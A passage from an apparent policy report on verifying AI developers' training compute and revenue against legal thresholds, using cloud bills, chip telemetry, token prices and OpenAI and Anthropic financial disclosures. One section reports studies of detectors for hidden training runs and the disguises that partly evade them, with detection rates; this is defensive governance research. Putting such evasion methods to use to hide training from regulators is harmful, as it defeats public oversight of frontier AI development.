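| Final run, without recomputation | 33 million | 4.8 × 10^25 | Count | Count |
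| Recomputation in the final run | 17 million | 2.4 × 10^25 | Count | Leave out |
| Discarded versions of the model | 10 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | Count | Leave out |
| Writing synthetic data | 10 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | Count | Probably leave out |
| Training a teacher model | 20 million | 2.9 × 10^25 | Count | Probably leave out |
| Work only to reduce risks | 5 million | 0.7 × 10^25 | Leave out | Unclear |

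The model's training compute was 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP under the industry rules and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP under those of Casper and colleagues. The second figure would put the model over the American threshold. The chips did the same work under either set of rules, and the provider's bill would be the same.

European law is closer to the broader view on at least one point. A recital of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in a model's cumulative training computation, along with the main training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on what developers should include in their estimates and how to make them.

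According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider under the guidelines if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that can't know or estimate the original figure can use fixed thresholds instead. A checker could estimate the modification's compute from the modifier's cloud bill and compare it with a fixed threshold, without the original developer's records.

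Casper and colleagues also propose that laws set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would bring a developer under the rules. This would give payment records a larger role. A developer that buys synthetic data from another company's model may not know how many operations the purchase involved, but it knows what it paid, and an auditor can check the payment. They also want developers to submit itemized reports with a reason for each estimate and exemption. An auditor could compare the specific figures in a report like the table above with the provider's hours.

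### How to tell training from inference

A cloud bill doesn't show which machines were training a model and which were serving customers, so a provider checking such a report has to work that out. Developers that use one pool of chips for both have to divide the hours by some rule, and they may keep that rule private, as Anthropic has.

Cluster size is the simplest clue and the closest to what a bill contains. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast shared network is much more likely than others to be training a large model. Scher and Thiergart explain that the network matters because, in large-scale training, thousands of chips continually exchange information about how to update the model. Efficient inference needs only dozens or perhaps a few hundred closely connected chips, because each group of chips can serve its own customers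 and has little to send to other groups. A big customer-facing service may still use as many chips as a training run, so the total number alone is weak evidence.

Activity over time can also help distinguish training from inference. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to use its chips at a fairly constant rate and exchange little data with the internet. Inference usually rises and falls with customer demand. It also has two stages that use the chip differently. Reading the user's input takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer one token at a time is limited mostly by the speed of the chip's memory.

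Training and inference also differ in how they draw power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training machines reached their peaks together, leaving operators about 3 percent of their power capacity to spare, compared with about 21 percent for inference machines.

Providers often collect such data already. Heim and colleagues propose that a provider record the patterns that known workloads produce on each type of cluster it rents out, ask large customers to declare their workloads, and check the declarations with automatic classification. Staff would follow up on uncertain cases.

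The early evidence for automatic workload classification came from academic computing centres. In 2022, researchers released the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which has measurements from more than 3,000 workloads on AI accelerators. Classifiers trained on it told workloads apart across ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy, though this is a different task from separating training from inference.

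Heim and colleagues give three more reasons for caution about this research. The researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than in a commercial cloud. They used few types and sizes of cluster. And a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Three studies from 2026 tested the question of training against inference directly.

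| Study | Measurements | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in chip readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | No more than 8 chips together |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power to one chip, 10 million times a second | 97% accuracy | One H200 |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power to a whole facility, at least twice a second | At least 96% of undisguised runs found, with 1% false alarms | Simulated data |

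In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 tests on nine models of Nvidia chip. They recorded nine readings that the chips produce automatically, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier caught 98.9 percent of training, with a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. If a provider applied it to 1,000 large customers, of whom 10 were training models, and the same rates held for each customer, it would flag all or nearly all of the 10 and about 30 of the other 990. A provider could use a flag to decide which customers to ask, but it would hardly prove that a customer was training a model.

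Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. An outside probe has an advantage over the chip's own readings when the suspect operates the data centre, because the operator could falsify readings that pass through its software. But someone would have to install and guard the probes.

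Kimpson and colleagues looked for a similar signal in the power use of a whole building. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their detector tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. They tested it on simulated power data in which one workload, either training or inference, accounted for 90 percent of the AI equipment's peak power. This is a reasonable model of a building devoted to one big run, but the test doesn't show whether the method works when a developer divides a building evenly between training and serving customers.

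All three groups also tried to fool their own detectors. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 types of disguise. Their classifier found at least 99.6 percent of training that was spread over several chips, even with disguises it hadn't seen. It did worst against an evader who had studied the classifier and used a new trick on a single chip, detecting 43 to 87 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp had most trouble with an operator that made small updates between long stretches of inference. Their improved classifier caught 48 to 88 percent of these cases, and at least 98 percent once they added a rule to look for the dip in power.

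Disguising a training run takes extra accelerator time, which could show up on a bill. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so the same training would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many accelerator-hours. Kimpson and colleagues found that the best way to hide from their detector was to drastically vary the amount of work in each training step. In small-scale experiments, this required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model, and over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. A developer might recover part of the cost if the inference it used as cover served real customers.

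A provider can probably tell ordinary large-scale training from inference when the customer isn't trying to hide it. The best results on real hardware come from small numbers of chips, and the only result for a whole facility comes from a simulation, so the error rate on a cluster of 20,000 chips is unknown. All three methods also need measurements taken during the run, so a checker who has only invoices can work only from cluster size and dates.

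### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

The methods above work best when a model learns from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming, another program or model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make successful attempts more likely. Generating these attempts is inference, and a developer may generate many answers to each problem but train the model on only some of them.

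This affects the compute estimate as well as the classification. Rahman and Tajdari note that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as many as generating it. If a model generates text and then trains on all of it, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But generation uses chips less efficiently, so it takes more than a quarter of the time. If the chips achieve 10 percent utilization while generating and 40 percent while training, generation accounts for 57 percent of the accelerator-hours.

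A checker who assumed 40 percent for the whole bill would overstate the operations by 75 percent, since the true average is about 23 percent. A checker who counted the generating machines as inference and left them out would miss more than half of the hours but only a quarter of the operations. If the developer threw away half of the generated text, the share of hours spent on generation would rise to 73 percent.

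Whether those hours should count again depends on the definition. California's law includes reinforcement learning in a model's training compute, and the first principle of Casper and colleagues would cover the generated attempts, because the developer used them to build the model. A provider would still have to recognize those hours, and the developer can generate attempts on separate machines that never update any parameters and may look exactly like machines that serve customers. These machines don't need a fast connection to the rest of the cluster, because they mainly send back text and occasionally receive a new version of the model.

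In the closest tests so far, Rahman and Tajdari mixed training with 2 to 20 times as much inference, or had a model learn continuously while answering requests. Their original classifier recognized only 52 to 60 percent of this as training. After they trained it on other disguises, it recognized 87 to 100 percent. But in these tests, the updates took place on the chips they were monitoring. Kimpson and colleagues' detector depends on a regular rhythm, and they tested it only on training in which all the chips work in step. Reinforcement learning can lack that rhythm, since some attempts take much longer to generate than others.

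*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more broadly that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as the two come to resemble each other and as models gain more of their ability from computing at the time of use. For reinforcement learning, a provider could look for other evidence, such as whether a group of machines receives requests from the internet or only from the developer's own cluster. Metered traffic into and out of the cluster could help show this. If 10,000 chips generated text for a month and almost none of it left the developer's account, they probably weren't serving customers, but the developer could have been testing a model or writing synthetic data rather than running reinforcement learning.

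## Estimating deployment from customers' payments

Some customers pay to use a developer's models, and their payments offer a second way to estimate how much people use those models. Revenue is the easiest measure to check because it differs from the sum of the payments only by accounting adjustments. Counting paying customers also requires knowing what each one bought. Estimating tokens requires an average price, and estimating inference compute also requires a guess at how much computation each token took.

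Payment records omit free users, which leaves a large gap for consumer products. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most of the generative AI tools consumers use remain free or close to it. OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Payments don't show what share of users pay, so a checker who knew that 5 million people paid for a chatbot couldn't tell whether it had 50 million users, a tenth of them paying, or 250 million, with one in fifty paying.

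### From dollars to tokens

Businesses that build a model into their own software usually access it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and pay by the token. Developers charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text it reads. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* puts the output price at three to five times the input price.

Suppose the imagined developer collects $100 million in API payments. It charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and its customers use three input tokens for each output token. Four million tokens then cost 3 × $4 + $20 = $32, or $8 per million on average:

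$100,000,000 ÷ $8 per million tokens = 12.5 trillion tokens

If customers had instead used a smaller model priced at $2 and $10, the average would have been $4 and the same sum would have bought 25 trillion tokens.

Few large customers pay the list price for everything. Many send the same long instructions or documents repeatedly, and a developer can save its intermediate results from the first reading (called caching) and charge much less for later ones. Developers also give batch discounts for work that can wait some hours, and large customers negotiate lower prices. The table applies some plausible discounts cumulatively to the $4 and $20 model.

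| Discount | Average price per million tokens | Tokens for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.00 | 12.5 trillion |
| 80% of input comes from the cache, at a tenth of the price | $5.84 | 17.1 trillion |
| Half of the work also goes in batches, at half price | $4.38 | 22.8 trillion |
| The customer has also negotiated 20% off | $3.50 | 28.5 trillion |

The table leaves out the separate fee that some developers charge for storing text in the cache. Anthropic cut this fee by 75 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). The cost of a token can therefore change even when the two main prices stay the same.

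The prices businesses actually pay are lower still. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for American companies, found that its customers paid an average of $0.72 per million tokens in April 2026. The average ranged from $0.07 for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to $1.42 for its GPT-5.5. Ramp's index later showed $0.56 for OpenAI and Anthropic together. At that price, $100 million buys about 179 trillion tokens, 14 times the estimate from list prices.

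The main reason is probably that software agents use far more than three input tokens for each output token, and most of that input comes from the cache. An agent that writes code, for example, may reread the same files at every step. With 30 input tokens per output token and 95 percent of the input cached, the model with list prices of $4 and $20 would cost an average of $1.21 per million tokens before any other discount.

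Figures for one large customer point to a similar price. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that Meta was using 70 trillion tokens a month in February and estimates that Meta accounts for 3 to 5 percent of Anthropic's sales. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.731 billion, according to the stock-market filing described in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). If Meta bought all of those tokens from Anthropic, and February's revenue was a third of the quarter's, Meta paid between $0.68 and $1.13 per million tokens. If some of the tokens came from other companies, Meta paid Anthropic a higher price per token.

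A checker also has to know when the customer bought the tokens. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the average price at $0.68, down 41 percent from a peak of $1.15 in March. (This is hard to reconcile with Ramp's average of $0.72 for April, so Ramp may have calculated the two differently.) The average fell partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices several times, and partly because customers changed what they bought. Fortune (2026) reports that companies were setting defaults that steered employees away from the most expensive models.

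Published prices would have shown only part of this decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that, across 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, the price of a given model fell by only about 10 percent a year, while prices adjusted for model quality fell by about 52 percent a year. Neither rate can be used to convert spending into tokens, because that requires the average price per token of what customers actually bought. Ornn (2026), a company that also tracks chip rental prices, sells daily indices of this average, which it calculates from paid transactions and weights by the number of tokens sold for each model.

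Even correct token counts are hard to compare between companies. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so two of them can get different counts for the same sentence, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining tokens*. Zhu also found that newer "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps, raised tokens per task faster than prices fell. A developer's token total could therefore double without its customers completing any more work.

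A checker can estimate inference compute from tokens using the common rule of thumb that a language model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter it uses. By this rule, processing 12.5 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that uses 100 billion parameters, and ten times as much for one that uses a trillion. The leading developers seldom publish how many parameters their models use.

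Cached tokens need little new computation. If the 179 trillion tokens had the agents' mix of input and output, only about 14 trillion of them would have required full computation, close to the 12.5 trillion in the first estimate. Prices loosely follow the cost of computing, so the amount customers paid may be a better guide to inference compute than a token total that includes cached tokens.

### Why subscriptions say little about tokens

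A subscriber on a flat plan pays the same whether they ask one question a month or thousands. If the developer collected all of its $100 million from $20 monthly plans, a checker could work out that it had sold 5 million of them. If half the money came from a $200 plan, there would be only 2.75 million subscriptions, so even counting subscribers requires knowing how much revenue came from each plan. Yearly discounts and company accounts with many seats complicate the count further.

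The number of tokens subscribers use could be almost anything up to their plan's limit. In *What on earth is going on with AI pricing and packaging?*, Verna, who works for the AI company Lovable, describes a $20 plan for Meta's Muse that allows 500 million tokens a week, or about 2.2 billion a month. The 5 million subscribers would use about 10,800 trillion tokens a month if they all used their full allowance, but 1 trillion if they averaged 200,000 each. Actual use is surely far below the limit, but the payments don't show how far. Other plans don't state a limit. Verna notes that Grok's more expensive plans offer 4 or 15 times the usage of a cheaper one whose allowance is not public.

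The share of revenue that a checker can convert into tokens depends on the developer. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains that Anthropic calls revenue from customers who pay for what they use "consumption-based". According to Freedom Bunker, which cites the company's filing, this made up $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. A checker with a good average price per token could convert the $13.1 billion into tokens, but not the remaining $3.2 billion. The share that can't be converted would be larger for a company that sells mainly to consumers.

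### Estimates from a sample of payments

Outsiders rarely have all of a developer's payment records, so investors and economists work from samples. Some research firms follow card transactions from a panel of consumers, with names removed, and scale the panel's spending up to the population. The merchant's name and a regular charge of $20 are enough to identify a likely subscriber and see when that person cancels. But a subscription bought through a phone may appear only as a payment to Apple or Google. People who agree to share their card data may also differ from everyone else.

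Consumer panels are a poor guide to companies that sell mainly to businesses, where a few customers can account for much of the revenue. The data firm YipitData found that the top 1 percent of Anthropic's customers provided 46 percent of its revenue in August, up from 25 percent a year earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's own filing, that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. A sample that left out those five would miss all of that revenue, and one that included them could easily give them too much weight.

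Ramp has the most detailed public data on business spending. Ramp says the sample for its monthly AI index has grown to more than 85,000 American companies and covers both card payments and invoices. In an account of its data, Ramp explains that each transaction comes with an itemized receipt or bill, so its economists can often see what a company bought as well as whom it paid. The index separates subscriptions, coding agents and API tokens. It also counts spending on rented GPUs, according to TechInformed, so some of the money in its AI total went to companies that don't develop models.

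Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 56.8 percent of the companies in the sample paid for AI in October. Anthropic had 44.8 percent of them as customers, OpenAI 40.6 percent and SpaceXAI 6.3 percent, with some companies paying more than one. That month, spending on tokens rose by 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic, while the average price per token fell by 21 percent. If these figures cover the same purchases, the number of tokens rose by about 28 percent, and a checker who measured growth in deployment by revenue would have missed nearly all of it.

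Ramp's sample doesn't represent American business as a whole. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) estimated that 50.4 percent of businesses paid for AI, while the government's estimate was 18.9 percent. Ramp says the estimates differ because the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, while Ramp looks at what they bought, and because Ramp's customers are more interested in technology than most. It also says its figure is too low because its data omit free tools and employees' personal accounts. That is true of use among Ramp's customers, but it doesn't make them typical of other companies.

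The dollar figures need even more caution, because 1 percent of the companies, about 850 in a sample of 85,000, account for 80 percent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Estimates for the biggest spenders also change after publication. Ramp first reported that the top 1 percent spent about $7,400 per employee in July, then raised this to about $8,000 when more July transactions arrived. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* gave $9,873, a third more than the first estimate, after its economists had added more AI vendors.

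Ramp can combine payments with records of token use to study questions that payments alone can't settle. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for signs that AI agents were working around the clock. If they were, token use would spread more evenly over the week, and Sunday's share would approach 14.3 percent (one seventh). Instead, it fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions (6.5 percent). Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. This is a reasonable conclusion about agents that run all week, but an agent that an employee starts on Tuesday morning and leaves alone until evening would look the same as a supervised one.

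Firms such as Sensor Tower and Appfigures estimate phone apps' downloads and sales, partly from the apps' store rankings and partly from figures that app makers share. These estimates work best for consumer chatbots. They miss subscriptions bought on the web and almost everything that businesses buy through an API, and the sales estimates usually include the store's commission, which the developer never receives.

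Routing services have unusually complete records of the business they handle. A service such as OpenRouter gives customers one account for models from many developers, forwards their requests and charges for the tokens they use. Its records therefore show both how many tokens each customer used and what the customer paid, so a checker wouldn't need to assume an average price. But its customers are likely to be people who compare models and switch often, while a large company with a negotiated contract has little reason to use a router.

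Only 3.6 percent of businesses in Ramp's sample, or 6.4 percent of those that paid for AI, used routing platforms. Ramp uses these figures as a rough measure of how many companies use openly released models, but warns that the figures are too high because the platforms also offer closed models. A developer's share of the tokens on a routing platform is better evidence of the developer's popularity among programmers than of its total deployment.

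### Gross and net revenue

A cloud marketplace that resells a developer's model usually bills the customer itself, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $20. The developer can report gross revenue of $100 and list the $20 as an expense, or it can report net revenue of $80, and its profit is the same either way.

Under the accounting rules, how much revenue a developer reports from a sale through a partner depends on whether the developer is the principal or the agent. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says this depends on who controls the relationship with the client and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal and reports the customer's full payment. OpenAI reports only its own share of certain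 sales through partners such as Microsoft.

This became a public dispute in April 2026. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic's accounting "makes revenue look bigger than it is", according to Gizmodo. She claimed that Anthropic's run rate of $30 billion was about $8 billion too high, partly because it counted the full value of sales it shared with Amazon and Google. The lower figure would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI, which had a run rate of about $24 billion. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* was sceptical of both companies' run rates and doubted Dresser's claim that OpenAI's figures were close to what a listed company would have to report.

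The argument for Anthropic's gross reporting is that its customers are buying Claude and the cloud companies are only distributing it. American accounting rules permit both gross and net reporting, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and McKenna says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would reduce its revenue by only 6 to 10 percent, whereas Dresser's $8 billion was 27 percent of the run rate.

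Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the October filing shows Anthropic's fees to partners, including the cloud companies, rising by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. That is about 17 percent of the half-year's revenue. If the whole increase was the marketplaces' share of resold model sales, net reporting would cut revenue by more than the source told Axios but by much less than Dresser claimed. Some of the fees may have been for other things, which would make the effect smaller. Dresser's memo also covered an earlier period, when the mix of sales may have been different.

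A checker who compares payment records with reported revenue has to account for marketplace fees. Cloud companies' marketplaces collected 48 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue, so the companies' transfers to Anthropic would fall well short of the revenue it reports from those sales. The difference would be the companies' fees, not a sign of false reporting. The checker can reconcile the two figures with the marketplace's own statement, which lists both the customer's payment and the fee.

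A checker who combines records from several companies may count the same money twice. In the example above, the customer's bank has a record of $100 going to the cloud company, and the developer's bank has a record of $80 arriving from it. These add up to $180, but the customer spent only $100. In a longer chain, a programmer might pay $20 for a coding tool whose maker spends $12 of it on a model through a marketplace, which passes $10 to the developer. The three payments total $42, but the developer's revenue was $12 or $10, depending on whether the marketplace's share is included. To avoid this, a checker can count each sale once, when someone buys the developer's model, and leave out both the later transfer and anything the buyer charges its own customers.

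### Checking a $500 million threshold

One channel's records can be enough to prove that a developer passed the $500 million revenue threshold in the three American state laws. Rijo reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025, so the records of any channel with at least 11 percent of its sales could have shown that it passed the threshold. In 2024 its revenue was $386 million, and confirming that it was below the threshold would have required the records of all its channels.

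The record holder could also have known early that Anthropic would qualify as a large developer. The company's revenue was about $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $787 million in the second, so its total for the year passed $500 million between April and June. Because the laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, Anthropic would not have qualified until January 2026.

When a developer is closer to the threshold, a processor's total needs several corrections. The corrected figure should exclude refunds and sales taxes, include any processing fees deducted before the payout, and count advance payments only as the developer delivers the service. Suppose a developer collects $530 million in a year, including $60 million for one-year subscriptions that all began on 1 December. By the end of the year it has earned only $5 million of the subscription money, so its revenue is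 $475 million. Prepaid API credits have the same effect. A processor can see when the customer paid but may not know when the developer delivered the service.

The choice between gross and net revenue could also decide whether a developer exceeds the $500 million threshold in California's law. If customers spend $560 million on a developer's models, including $300 million through marketplaces that keep a quarter, the developer's gross revenue is $560 million and its net revenue is $485 million. The law refers to "gross revenues", which seems to mean the larger figure, but a developer that reports net revenue could argue that the marketplaces' share was never its revenue.

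Payment processors have very little data on some sales channels. Anthropic has about 250 customers that each spend at least $10 million a year, according to Hindustan Times, so together they must account for at least $2.5 billion a year. Customers of that size probably pay by bank transfer or through a cloud company rather than by card. A card processor's records would also omit app-store sales and licence fees, and a marketplace's records would omit the developer's direct sales.

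Affiliates' revenue also counts, but it is even harder to count accurately. A foreign subsidiary may use another processor, or have its own account with the same one under a different name. The processor's know-your-customer checks may show that the two accounts have the same owner, but only if the processor compares them. The processor would then have to exclude payments between affiliates, which add nothing to the group's sales.

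An affiliate's revenue may also have nothing to do with AI. If a frontier developer earned $40 million from its models and belonged to a retailer with $10 billion in sales, it would appear to count as large. But payments for its models would total less than a tenth of the threshold, so a checker would learn more from the retailer's annual report.

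## OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims compared with disclosed bills and revenue

In November 2025, Ed Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* gave quarterly figures for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, taken from documents Zitron had seen. A year later, Anthropic published its accounts so that it could sell shares to the public. Outsiders can now compare some of the two companies' claims with bills and revenue, although OpenAI's figures come from a leak and Anthropic's come from the company itself.

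### OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

During the seven quarters in the leak, OpenAI rented computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud and also owed Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. A checker who knows the revenue-share payments can divide them by 0.20 to estimate the revenue. For 2024:

$493.8 million ÷ 0.20 = $2.47 billion

| Period | Inference spending on Azure | Revenue share paid to Microsoft | Revenue implied by a 20% share | Revenue in press reports |
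|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.77 billion | $493.8 million | $2.47 billion | $3.7 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $5.02 billion | $454.7 million | $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion |
| First nine months of 2025 | $8.67 billion | $865.9 million | $4.33 billion | No comparable figure |

The $3.7 billion began as a projection in September 2024. The technology news site The Information later reported that OpenAI's $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 was about 16 percent more than it had earned in all of 2024, which also gives $3.7 billion. (Zitron gets $3.6 billion because he subtracts 16 percent from $4.3 billion instead of dividing by 1.16.)

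Dividing OpenAI's leaked payments to Microsoft by 0.20 gives only a minimum for OpenAI's revenue, and the actual figure is probably higher, because Microsoft also owes OpenAI money. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure and uses them in Bing, and it owes OpenAI about 20 percent of that revenue. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, citing TechCrunch, explains that Microsoft subtracted this debt before arriving at the leaked figures.

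Twenty percent of $3.7 billion is $740 million, which is $246 million more than OpenAI paid for 2024. To explain the gap, Microsoft would have had to subtract that much, which it would have owed on $1.2 billion of its own sales at the same 20% rate. For the first half of 2025, the same calculation gives sales of $2.0 billion. Both sales estimates are somewhat too high if OpenAI's reported revenue already included the money it received from Microsoft. The leaked figures don't include Microsoft's sales, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

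A checker couldn't correct the estimate by a fixed percentage, because the error grew. The leaked payments implied 33 percent less revenue than the press reported for 2024 and 47 percent less for the first half of 2025. They also can't confirm or refute OpenAI's claim that it reached an annual run rate of $10 billion, or about $833 million a month, by June 2025. They imply at least $414 million a month for that quarter, which is about half the claimed rate but only a minimum.

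Even so, OpenAI's payments imply at least $934 million of revenue in the first half of 2024. If the $500 million threshold in the American state laws had applied then, Microsoft's records could have shown within six months that OpenAI would exceed it.

The Information had reported that OpenAI's inference costs were $2 billion for 2024 and that its "cost of revenue", which Zitron takes to be inference, was $2.5 billion for the first half of 2025. The leaked inference figures are about twice as high in both periods. Inference that OpenAI ran on other clouds can't explain the gap, since it would make OpenAI's total even larger. Late payments can't explain it either, because Zitron says the amounts follow accrual accounting, which records costs in the quarter they are incurred.

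The two sets of figures may be based on different definitions of inference. A company can leave inference for free users and its own researchers out of its cost of revenue, while the cloud provider bills for all the machines. If paying customers accounted for about half of OpenAI's inference on Azure, both sets could be correct.

The $8.67 billion also gives a rough idea of deployment. At $2 to $4 per accelerator-hour, it would have paid for 330,000 to 660,000 chips running continuously for nine months. OpenAI may have paid a lower rate than other customers, in which case the number of chips would be higher.

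The leak contains no figure for training. According to The Decoder's summary of TechCrunch's report, Microsoft credits covered much of OpenAI's training costs, while OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash. A bank could therefore have a fairly complete record of OpenAI's inference spending on Azure but miss much of the cost of training.

Neither company has confirmed the leaked amounts. Zitron discussed them with a Financial Times reporter before publication, and both companies declined to comment to the newspaper. Other press reports support the 20 percent share and the payments in both directions. TechCrunch is the source for the netting and the credits. The quarterly amounts depend on the leaked documents.

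### Anthropic's prospectus

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. American securities rules require independent auditors to examine the annual accounts in a prospectus, so the 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion comes from audited statements. The 2026 results are unaudited, and run rates and customer counts aren't part of the financial statements.

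The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reviews prospectuses but doesn't certify that they are accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The company can still face lawsuits and penalties if the document misleads investors, so its figures deserve more weight than those in a press release. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. As a listed company, Anthropic will now have to publish audited accounts every year.

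| | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $4.59 billion | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $7.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.50 | $0.63 | $1.82 | $1.72 |

The compute figure for all of 2025 comes from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and the third-quarter figure comes from the research firm Sacra. A checker can't work out a developer's computing from its revenue, as the last row of the table shows. A ratio of compute spending to revenue that was right for the first half of 2025 would have put Anthropic's compute bill a year later at about $33 billion, nearly four times the true figure.

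Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or about $2.2 billion. They bill those customers themselves, so their ledgers are a separate record of those sales. Both also supply Anthropic with computing power, and Hindustan Times notes that they invest in Anthropic and compete with it.

Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is mainly what it spends to run Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of its compute and infrastructure expense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million more, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

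These amounts depend on how Anthropic divides its costs. According to the filing, the company runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It doesn't publicly disclose its method for splitting the bill, though auditors can examine the method when they review the annual accounts. Even with every supplier's invoices, a checker could confirm the $8.95 billion but not the $2.38 billion.

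PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, got this split badly wrong before the filing. It estimated from data on computing that Anthropic kept about 44 percent of its second-quarter revenue after the cost of serving customers. The prospectus puts this margin at 85 percent for the half-year. A margin of 44 percent would mean Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on serving customers in the second quarter, more than the $5.6 billion it spent on all computing. PitchBook may have counted some costs that Anthropic classes as sales and marketing, but Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 66 percent even after partner fees and marketing.

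The third quarter also shows how prices can distort an estimate of computing based on spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose by 78 percent from the second quarter, but $5.0 billion of it was for short-term rentals, which the company says cost "significantly more" than its long contracts. If they cost 50 percent more, and the company had rented nothing on short terms in the second quarter, its computing would have grown by only 48 percent.

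Because of price cuts, Anthropic's revenue growth understated the growth in use. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 47 percent that quarter and would have grown by 52 percent without about $600 million in price reductions and contractual discounts. A payment processor would have recorded only the lower figure.

Payment records can also mislead about who is using a model. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI developers that train their models on Claude's answers. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of real revenue in the first nine months of the year from customers who may have hidden their identity or purpose.

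### Run rates against reported revenue

Before it published accounts, Anthropic mostly described its growth through run rates. The figures went from about $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), to about $9 billion at the end, according to a company statement quoted by Asianet Newsable. If sales grew at a constant percentage rate in between, the year's revenue was the increase divided by the natural logarithm (ln) of the growth factor:

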